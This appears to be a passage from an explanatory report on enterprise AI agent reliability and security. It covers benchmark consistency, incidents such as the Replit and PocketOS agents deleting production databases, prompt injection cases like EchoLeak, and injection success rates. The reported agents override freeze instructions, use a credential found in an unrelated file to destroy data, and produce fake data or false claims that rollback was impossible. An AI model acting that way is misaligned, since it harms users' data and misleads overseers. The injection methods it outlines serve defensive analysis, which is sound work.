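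### Whether better models make reliability redundant

An obvious objection is that a separate science of reliability might be a waste of effort if models keep improving. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it can be fully confident every time without being wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues answer this in an appendix. They accept that the argument holds at 100% accuracy, but point out that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers keep making harder benchmarks. As long as models make mistakes, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic agents do. A model can also do well on a benchmark but badly when users word their requests differently.

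The point about harder benchmarks is the weakest part of the reply. Many company tasks, such as processing invoices, don't get harder when a new model comes out. On a fixed job, an agent may become so accurate that the distinction hardly matters. At 99.9% success per task, even the erratic agent gets all five tries right 99.5% of the time. The tracker's results also partly support the objection, since the four most accurate agents are also the four most reliable.

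The rest of the reply is more convincing, and tests of newer models support it. The average success rates of GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 differed by one percentage point, but their rates of succeeding in all 20 tries differed by 29. Wan and colleagues found the same pattern across 19 models, where the gap between best and worst was only seven points for succeeding at least once in five tries but 44 points for succeeding all five times.

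Some kinds of failure also seem to have little to do with general ability. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated office workday, with other language models playing their coworkers. The tasks were technically easy, and the hard part was working out what the agent was allowed to decide, promise or share. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, completed 84.0% of tasks in at least one of three runs but only 50.0% in all three.

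In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director who had to move a local show and deal with an advertiser. It did everything right in one of three runs, which showed it could do the job. In the other two, it offered the advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it, and in one of those it then tried to take the offer back.

Across the models tested, performance on most checks correlated strongly (0.87) with a general index of AI capability. For checks on keeping information confidential, the correlation was only 0.30. Giving the models more time to reason cut failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. More capable models may eventually fix this too, but given these results, a company shouldn't assume that its next upgrade will.

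The failure rates in *CoworkerBench* are high partly by design, because each task was one that at least one of four leading models had failed during development. Barres works for Mercor, which supplies experts and training data to AI developers and so benefits when models have visible weaknesses that more training could fix.

Rabanser and colleagues also discuss whether reliability is always desirable. A brainstorming tool isn't much use if it gives the same ten ideas every time. They suggest that companies drop or reweight the metrics that don't suit the job. An invoice agent should find the same amount owed every time, but it doesn't need to look things up in the same order.

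### What a company can learn from its own tests

The Princeton results come from two benchmarks, each run with a single harness. A different harness could change the findings, and neither benchmark covers invoices, insurance or code. The 26 airline tasks are a small sample for measuring rare violations. A 2024 model, GPT-4o, judged safety. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in live use.

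The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, and stronger ones have come out since. Results on later benchmarks still show large gaps between occasional and repeated success, but the tasks are different, so they can't establish whether the slow trend in reliability has continued.

A company testing an agent on its own work therefore needs to run each task more than once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes research papers for too often relying on a single run per task. Five runs are better, but even five clean runs can't rule out a 45% failure rate with 95% confidence, because an agent that fails that often still has about a 5% chance of getting through all five without a mistake. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% at the same confidence level takes 59 clean runs.

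Those runs should include reworded requests, broken tools and the unusual cases that come up at the end of the month, since 59 copies of one simple invoice would test only that invoice. Ruling out rarer, more serious failures takes many more runs. To be 95% confident that an agent destroys data in fewer than one task in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 runs in which no data is destroyed. At 10,000 tasks a month, that rate would still allow up to ten such failures a month.

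## Damage done by agents when nobody attacks them

A safety failure is harm, or a near miss, that an agent causes by its own action with no attacker involved. An agent that deletes customer records while tidying a database has caused a safety failure. An attempted deletion that fails only because the agent's credential happens to have expired also counts, since the agent behaved no better. If the agent deleted the records because someone had hidden an instruction to do so in an email it read, the cause would be prompt injection, which calls for different defences.

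An agent can have a safety failure while doing its job, as the one in Gray Swan's shared-storage scenario did.

The definition does not specify who was at fault. An agent may do damage with access that a person should never have given it, and the companies involved often disagree about whether to blame the agent or the access. In either case, the agent took the action and nobody tricked it into doing so.

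### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps from plain-language instructions. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days working with the agent on a front end, the part of an app that users see, for a database of business contacts.

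Lemkin had built his app and kept its database on Replit, so the agent that wrote the app's code could also run commands on the live data. He had told the agent to "freeze" the code. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) describes an instruction not to change any code without permission, and SFist (2025) mentions an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

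These rules were only text for the model to read. Replit's software did not enforce the freeze or separate the development version of the app from the production (live) version.

On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the entire database. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies were lost, though a newsletter is weak evidence for such exact figures. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent also reportedly produced fake data and test results.

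When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he wrote in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Replit's own documentation, quoted by The Stack, already stated that a rollback covers database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin suspected the agent had either invented its answer or not known about the recovery options.

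The false answer could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If Lemkin had believed it and started over, he would have lost data that he could have restored.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable", said it should never have been possible, and offered Lemkin a refund. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking live code. According to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, Masad also said that Replit had backups all along, but the same article describes Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes.

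The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic failure of judgment", and much of the coverage repeated this explanation. The model generated it after the event, so it is weak evidence about the cause. The agent was wrong about whether backups existed, and it could just as easily be wrong about why it ran the command.

### Kiro and the AWS outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer stopped working in part of mainland China. Customers use the service to see what they are spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. Amazon and the press give different explanations for the outage.

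The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Employees told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the user and gave them the user's permissions. Such a change normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers didn't need it here. A senior AWS employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

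Amazon published a statement the next day that attributes the interruption to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denies that AI caused it. The fault lay in a role, a set of permissions that a person or program can use. Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

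Amazon considers the event very minor. It affected one service in one of 39 regions, did not affect computing, storage or databases, and prompted no customer inquiries. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes the company placing it in one of its two regions in mainland China, so the two sides agree on the location.

They also agree that somebody had more access than they should have had, and that a change reached a live system without a second person's review. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, the check that the employees said was missing. Amazon's statement doesn't describe what Kiro did, but the company acknowledged that an AI tool was involved, calling this a "coincidence".

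The dispute is therefore about what caused the outage, and Amazon has a good argument. An engineer who ran the same command under the same role would have caused the same outage, and a correctly configured role would have stopped both the engineer and the agent. Rebuilding an environment from scratch is also a normal repair on many cloud systems, so Kiro's choice may have been sensible in general and wrong only for a live service.

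The argument shows that a person could have caused the outage, but an engineer facing the same problem might have tried something smaller first. The Financial Times' report doesn't settle this either, because it doesn't describe the problem Kiro was trying to solve. Amazon sells Kiro and has a reason to defend it, while the newspaper's sources were anonymous and some of the employees it interviewed were sceptical of the company's push to use AI tools.

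Employees also described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon told the Financial Times that this incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service, and in its own statement it called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false".

### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, described the loss the next day, while the data was still missing, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. After the data was recovered, Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

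Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it deleted a Railway volume, a unit of storage, to fix the problem, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do this the agent needed a credential, and it found a Railway API token in a file unrelated to the task. Jer Crane, the founder, and Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway both describe this token and reproduce the command, which went to Railway's own address. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes an AWS key instead, but Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about much else and would have no reason to invent the same token.

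Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains. He didn't know that it could also delete storage, and wrote that he would never have kept it in a file if he had known. Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the widest access Railway offers, covering everything in the account. He admits that Railway's steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick, and that the easiest option created a token with more access than the work required.

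Crane complained that Railway didn't offer narrower tokens, while Abdelwahab points out that users could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment. A token limited to the staging environment should have been useless against the live database. But those limits control which part of an account a token covers, and Crane wanted limits on which actions it allows. A token for managing the live site's domains might still have been able to delete that site's storage.

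Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API carried out the same deletion immediately, with no confirmation step. Crane says the whole thing took nine seconds, so even an engineer watching the screen would have had little chance to stop it.

PocketOS had written rules for the agent. When asked afterwards to explain itself, the agent quoted one that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, so the rule didn't literally forbid the deletion, although its purpose clearly covered it, as the agent acknowledged.

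As with Replit, the agent's explanation is a poor guide to why it acted. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises readers to be skeptical of some of the details because the chatbot supplied them. Railway confirmed the deletion, the token and the missing confirmation, so those facts don't depend on the agent's account.

The backups seemed to be gone too. Crane says Railway kept a volume's ordinary backups in the volume itself, and he quotes its documentation as stating that wiping a volume deletes them. The newest backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect their rental cars and the staff had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his clients reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

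Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer had asked for any. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, spoke to Crane on Sunday, and the company restored the data within 30 minutes of that conversation, as both men confirm in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion on Friday, but more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether recovery was possible.

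Crane blames Cursor for advertising safeguards that didn't work, but he blames Railway more, for its tokens, API and backups. "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing," he wrote. Abdelwahab argues that the API received a valid token and processed the request like any other. But he doesn't defend the design, and Railway changed it within days. Anyone who deletes a volume through the API now has 48 hours to undo it.

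PocketOS got its data back, and the lasting harm was a weekend of disruption for its customers and the work of sorting out the records. Many articles about the incident draw on Crane's original post and describe the loss as permanent or nearly so.

### Two later reports

In July 2026 a developer described on Reddit how Claude Opus 5 had wiped his website's live database. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026), the developer had connected the agent directly to the database and let it run commands and fix problems on its own. The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing database structure. One Prisma command needs a "shadow" database, a throwaway copy that Prisma empties and rebuilds. The agent gave that command the address of the live database, so Prisma emptied the live database instead.

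Prisma emptied all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Backups restored some of the data, and the developer had to rebuild the rest from other sources. It was a personal project, and his account is the only source for the story.

The damage came from a comparison that the agent ran with one wrong address. The agent never issued an obvious command to delete anything, so a filter that blocked words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let the command through.

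It behaved better afterwards than Replit's agent did. It stopped, checked for damage, and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, although this didn't bring the tables back. It is one counterexample to Abdelwahab's argument that agents, unlike people, tend to carry on after a mistake instead of stopping to ask for help, and sometimes make things worse.

The other report is probably not about an agent. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* repeated a claim about the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Gil (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes an Entire Season of Reality TV Show*, unnamed sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company, Mastiff, had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished second season. The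 broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from November to 2027.

*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and found that a person had deleted the show and a backup had failed, with no AI involved. The editors still have the raw footage and are re-editing the season. A broadcaster might prefer to blame an unnamed person rather than a new technology it had let onto a server, but TV4 made its denial on the record, while the claim that an agent deleted the show comes from anonymous sources.

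AI companies also disclosed cases in 2026 in which their own agents had taken unintended actions on outside systems.

### What the cases have in common

Four weaknesses recur, though not in every case. The table leaves out the television show.

| | Access beyond the task | Test and live systems confused | Rule given only as an instruction | Backups within the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
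| Replit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, the rollback worked |
| Kiro | Yes, on both accounts | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, the offsite copies survived |
| July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not reported | Not reported, some backups survived |

Excess access is the only factor that appears in all four cases. It can arise without recklessness. Crane ended up with the kind of token that was easiest to create, and the agent at Amazon received the engineer's permissions. Companies often give engineers wide permissions because they may need them in an emergency, and rely on their judgement the rest of the time, but an agent with the same permissions may lack that judgement.

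In the PocketOS case, Crane never gave the agent the token. An agent that can read files can use any credential it finds in them, so a list of the tools a company has connected may seriously understate what the agent can do.

Agents confuse test and live systems partly because the two can look nearly the same to them. A storage volume may appear as a string of random letters and digits, and a database as a web address. A developer remembers which one customers are using, but an agent has to check or guess if nothing in its context identifies the live system. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had assumed a staging deletion would affect only staging. That explanation may not be accurate, but the mistake it describes is easy to make.

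Written instructions failed in two ways. Replit's agent disobeyed an instruction that clearly applied, while the PocketOS rule mentioned git commands and the agent did something worse that wasn't a git command. Strict wording did greatly reduce cheating in Kouremetis's hacking exercises, but did not end it. A similar reduction would be welcome in most office work, but it is far from enough if the remaining failures include deleting a company's database.

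Backups made the biggest difference to how the cases ended. Lemkin and Crane got their data back, and most of the harm was lost time. Crane was lucky, because he didn't know the copies of his data existed. If his host had not kept offsite copies, the same nine-second deletion would have permanently erased three months of his customers' bookings.

All of these weaknesses predate AI agents. People have long deleted live databases by mistake, and no agent was involved in the lost season TV4 describes. This supports Amazon's view that access is what needs fixing. Narrower permissions, separate test systems and protected backups would have prevented or limited most of this damage, whether a person or an agent caused it.

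Agents still change the risk. Abdelwahab, who has watched them use Railway's systems, says they move faster than people, take more steps, and act in ways less closely tied to what someone asked for. An employee who couldn't log in to a test system would be unlikely to search unrelated files for a password with more access and use it to delete storage. A company might have had a carelessly handled token for years without harm because no employee would have thought to use it that way.

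The models in these cases are also no longer the latest, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. Public incidents can't establish whether they do, because companies give more capable models more work and access. The number of accidents could therefore rise even if each new model makes mistakes less often.

### The Agent Incident Registry

A few famous cases can't show how common such failures are. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the largest incident collection focused specifically on agents. It started with 602 candidates from incident databases, security advisories, press reports, court records and other sources. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026.

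In the registry, a safety failure is an event that no adversary triggered, and near misses are included. The registry has 92 safety failures, and in 87 of them a real person or organisation suffered a consequence.

The share of safety failures that do harm may be lower than 95%, because most near misses probably never become public. A company whose agent almost deletes a database has little reason to announce it. The 87 cases show that harm without an attacker has happened many times.

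Of the 92 safety failures, 44 involved autonomous physical machines that don't use generative AI, which the registry also covers. In another ten, the AI system didn't take the harmful action itself, for example because a person acted on what it had produced. In the remaining 38, a generative AI system acted, and 34 of these cases involved real harm. Only these 38 resemble failures by an enterprise agent.

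Cyera, which sells data security, advertises 188 cases of damage without an attacker in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, about twice as many as the registry. Such totals depend heavily on what the compiler includes. Kumar and colleagues require a quotation from a source for every record, which proves that someone made the claim but not that it is true. The Swedish television story could have met that requirement before TV4 denied it.

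Kumar and colleagues work for Anaconda, which sells agent-security products, and they acknowledge that this is a conflict of interest in choosing and labelling cases. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, which made the review less independent. Kumar and colleagues nonetheless set unusually strict limits on what readers may conclude from their paper.

That strictness matters most for Kumar and colleagues' comparison of harm by level of autonomy. They took the 336 cases in which a generative system acted and grouped them by how much the system did on its own. The share with real harm was 8% for assistants, 8% for systems that needed approval for consequential actions, 24% for semi-autonomous systems (including Replit's agent) and 54% for fully autonomous ones. The share for fully autonomous systems was nearly seven times that for assistants, which could suggest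 that autonomy makes agents that much more dangerous.

The percentages are shares of published records, and nobody knows how many agents of each kind ran without incident. Suppose assistants and autonomous agents are equally dangerous, each doing harm in 10 of 10,000 deployments. Security researchers also publish 110 flaws in assistants and 10 in autonomous agents, all found before anyone is hurt. Then 10 of the 120 records on assistants involve harm (8%), compared with 10 of the 20 on autonomous agents (50%), and the gap comes entirely from what the researchers chose to study.

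Something like this happened in the registry. The table gives the number of records with real harm, out of all records of that kind.

| How the case became public | Assistants | Fully autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 17 of 17 |
| Safety failure | 4 of 4 | 13 of 16 |
| Flaw disclosed by a researcher or vendor | 1 of 57 | 1 of 20 |
| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 1 of 6 |
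| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Disclosed flaws and demonstrations hardly ever involve real harm, because the aim is to find problems before they cause any. They make up 92% of the records for assistants but only 44% of those for fully autonomous systems. Among safety failures alone, harm was more common with assistants (all four cases) than with autonomous systems (13 of 16), the reverse of the overall pattern, though four cases are far too few to support a conclusion.

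Kumar and colleagues also recalculated the shares for the full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of sources. The results were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, so the steep rise disappeared. They don't treat these figures as a corrected estimate, since some of the groups used to calculate them contain only one or two records.

The autonomy labels cause a further problem. Kumar and colleagues based them on what the system did during the incident, not on how the company had set it up. An agent that asks permission to delete a database and is refused usually leaves no public record. If it deletes the database without asking, it may enter the registry with a higher level of autonomy and a record of real harm. The registry therefore misses most cases in which an approval step worked, so it is a poor source of evidence about whether such steps work.

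None of this makes autonomy safe. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds at PocketOS, but a required approval before the deletion would have given Crane a chance to refuse. Measuring the effect of requiring approval would take different data, such as the number of harmful actions per thousand tasks when the same agent does the same work with and without it.

The registry can't confirm the pattern of excess access either, because the agent's tools are unknown in all 487 records. For 390 of them, the sources also give no information on how any safeguards performed. Companies could fill many of these gaps if their published accounts of accidents stated what the agent was able to do, as well as what it did.

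The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, all of which contain an instruction planted by an attacker. An agent could pass them all and still delete a live database that it mistook for a test copy. A company therefore also needs tests without an attacker, in which a login fails and a nearby file contains a stronger credential, to check whether the agent leaves that credential alone.

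## Agents misled by hostile content or stolen access

An invoice agent has to read the invoices it receives, and anyone can send one. If an attacker hides an instruction in an invoice and the agent follows it, the company has suffered a prompt injection. The attacker doesn't need an account at the company because the agent carries out the instruction using its own.

The weakness arises because a model reads everything in its context as a single stream, whether it came from the company, the user or a stranger's email. Developers can label the parts and train the model to prioritise some of them, but the labels are only more input, and the model sometimes fails to act on them. Retrieved text can therefore shape an agent's behaviour "as directly as user instructions", according to OpenAI's guide for security chiefs.

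Databases once had a similar problem, where text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. An agent can't ignore every request in an email either, because acting on emails is often its job.

### The confused deputy

"Confused deputy" is an older term in computer security for a closely related problem, in which a program with more access than the person making a request misuses that access on the person's behalf. For example, a program on an office server might be able to write to the billing records and let users choose where to save their output. If a user who isn't allowed to change the billing records chooses them as the save location, the program overwrites the records.

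The usual remedy is for the program to check the user's rights as well as its own. This is harder for an agent because, after reading forty emails and a spreadsheet, it may have no reliable record of which one led to a particular action, so it is unclear whose rights to check.

An agent can also leak its access to another agent. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that holds a powerful token for GitHub, a service for storing code. When the assistant hands a task to a less trusted agent, it leaks the token too. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then get it to publish or delete a private project.

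### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending an employee one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and the researchers published it on 11 June as EchoLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

The employee did not have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the hostile email along with genuine documents, and the planted text could make it send sensitive information to the attacker. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) says that anything in Copilot's context could have leaked, including the chat history and files it had fetched. It compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged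 one to reach protected files, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

The email got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions. Ravia explains that such an email is hard to detect because its text could pass for instructions to the person receiving it. Office email is full of requests, so a filter that blocked them all would block most of the company's work. As far as his team knew, no setting or user behaviour could have prevented the attack, so customers depended on Microsoft to fix it.

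Aim sold protection against this kind of attack, and Ravia's article promotes that protection. The flaw is real, since Microsoft fixed it and scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, while The Hacker News reports only that there was no evidence of malicious use.

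In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral call the exploit "real-world", and it worked against a live product. But Kumar and colleagues list it in their incident registry as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. Most disclosed flaws in the registry also have no documented harm, whereas 92 of its 110 attacks or attempted attacks in real use did harm.

### Salesloft Drift

One of the largest thefts involving an AI product involved Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors, and did not require anyone to mislead a model. Many of these companies connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, which let one service use another on the company's behalf without a password.

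Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* describes how an attacker got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. The attacker then reached Drift's systems on Amazon's cloud, stole the tokens for customers' connections, and used them to collect data. The requests Salesforce received carried valid Drift credentials.

Google's investigators date the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The attacker exported large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

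Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reported that an attacker first logged in to its Salesforce system on 12 August and spent several days working out what was there. On 17 August the attacker exported the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare did not learn of the problem until 23 August.

Customers sometimes paste keys into support messages. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. It also apologised, writing that "we are responsible for the choice of tools we use". The Record reports that two security companies, Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, confirmed that they had also lost customer information.

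The companies had given Drift standing access to their customer records, and anyone with the token could use that access. The attacker did not need to interact with the chatbot, so even one that resisted every prompt injection would not have helped.

### Related risks on OWASP's list

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, companies and other specialists contributed, according to OWASP (2025). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario led the work, and the descriptions below draw on their *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) and on Sotiropoulos's slides.

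| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent towards an attacker's aims |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with access it should not have |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or plug-in changes the agent's behaviour |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
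| Memory and context poisoning | False information stays in the agent's memory and affects later tasks |
| Insecure communication between agents | Forged or altered messages mislead other agents |
| Cascading failures | One error or attack spreads through connected agents |
| Exploitation of human trust | A convincing explanation leads a person to approve something harmful |
| Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose and may conceal this |

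Sotiropoulos and colleagues give EchoLeak as an example of goal hijack. The Drift thefts are harder to classify. The use of stolen credentials suggests identity abuse, but Cloudflare calls the episode a supply chain attack because the weakness was in another company's product. The categories overlap, and Kumar and colleagues let each record in their registry have several.

Memory poisoning is a particular worry for companies because deleting the hostile email may not end the attack. If the agent has saved a false bank account number for a supplier, it may use that number weeks later in a task that involves no suspicious text.

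The list also includes accidents. It puts the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database under rogue agents, although the agent may not have been concealing anything. The ten headings are useful for checking that a company has considered each kind of failure, but they don't show how often each kind occurs.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Copilot had access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) calls these three properties the "lethal trifecta" in a post also titled *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Together, they let an attacker use untrusted content to direct the agent to send private data to the attacker.

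Suppose a support agent reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts and sends replies. A hostile email could make it send one customer's records to someone else. The table shows how the outcome changes if the company removes one property.

| Change to the agent | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| It can't look up accounts | It sends a false or offensive reply, but has no customer records to include |
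| It reads only requests typed by staff | It sends records to the wrong person by mistake, but an outsider can't direct it |
| It saves drafts and can't send anything | It puts another customer's records in a draft, which leaks only if a person sends it |

Each change makes the agent less useful and is harder to make than it looks. Outsiders' text turns up in shared documents, calendar invitations and suppliers' PDFs. Data can leave through actions that don't look like sending, such as requesting a web page whose address contains the stolen information. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't necessarily help, because the one that reads the emails may include the hostile instruction in its summary. Similarly, OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination, because a tool that reads records and a tool that sends messages may each seem acceptable when reviewed separately.

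The three properties are the conditions for data theft, but other kinds of harm can require fewer of them. An agent that reads invoices and makes payments could pay a fraudster without revealing any private data.

When an attacker steals an agent's credentials, only the agent's access to data matters, because the attacker can issue commands and take the data without the agent's help. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift but had never connected it to Salesforce, and it says this greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. It still replaced its Drift credentials as a precaution. Larsen and colleagues found that the attacker could read email only in accounts whose owners had specifically linked them to Drift.

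### How often attacks succeed

AI developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards, and some now include how often prompt injection attacks succeed. The technology news site VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the previous model's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, but the tests differ, so the two models' rates are not directly comparable.

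| Model and setting | Attempts | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | 10 | 33.6% |
| | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no extra safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |

The same model that withstood every attack while coding was quite easy to mislead when it worked through a graphical interface, clicking and typing as a person would. A company should therefore look for the result closest to its own use. It should also check how many attempts the attacker had.

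OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust to injection through outside content, according to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026). The reported figure doesn't include the number of attempts, so a buyer can't tell how the model would fare against an attacker who keeps trying.

Repeated attempts make an attack more dangerous because the attacker needs to succeed only once. By the pass@k formula, an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

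Real attempts are not independent. A single attempt against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, so the formula predicts that more than 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts, but in measurements 63% did. Some targets probably resist almost every attempt, so more attempts on them achieve little, while others fail after a few. A company can't assume that its own agent is one of the resistant ones.

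An attacker can also spread attempts across many companies, since sending a thousand more emails costs almost nothing. If the attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 companies and the average success rate is 1%, there will be ten victims on average, whether or not the attempts are independent.

The published rates may overstate the danger in some respects. Gray Swan's benchmark uses strong attacks, and most hostile emails are probably cruder. A company that monitors its agent may also notice a failed attempt and block the sender before the hundredth try.

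### Whether better models are enough

One argument for relying on better models is that they are becoming more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark, and in a later card it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of this kind. If this progress continues, successful attacks may become rare enough for companies to treat them like other business losses, just as they let employees use email even though some fall for fraudulent messages.

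A model that resists injection can also keep all its tools, whereas restrictions take away useful abilities. Controls outside the model can fail too. EchoLeak got past several, including one meant to keep external links out of Copilot's answers.

But newer models still have weaknesses. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark based on office work, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and benefits from such findings, but OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, takes a similar view. Its guide warns, "Instructions alone are a weak defense," and calls for limits that still work when a model has been misled.

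OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. An attacker has planted text in the project instructing the agent to install an unapproved software package and turn off a security test. The project's rules block both changes, and the agent can propose code but can't merge it. The agent may waste time on the attacker's instructions, but nothing harmful reaches the live product.

How well an agent needs to resist hostile content depends on how much damage one successful attack could do. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and follows 0.1% of them, or about one a year. The company can tolerate that rate if the result is a strange draft that an employee deletes. But if the result is the loss of the whole customer database, even a model that follows a tenth as many would be expected to lose it about once a decade.

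For actions that serious, the company needs a limit that doesn't depend on the model, such as a restriction on where the agent can send data or a credential that soon expires. Better training still helps, because it leaves fewer attacks for the limit to stop. If the model and the limit would each stop 99% of attacks on their own, together they let through one in 10,000, provided that attacks that fool the model are no more likely than others to get past the limit.

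## Blast radius: what it means and how to estimate it

Estimating an agent's blast radius means working out the most damage it could cause. An attacker who misleads an invoice agent, for example, can steal only as much as the agent is able to pay, and the same limit applies to the agent's own mistakes.

### From explosives to cloud computing

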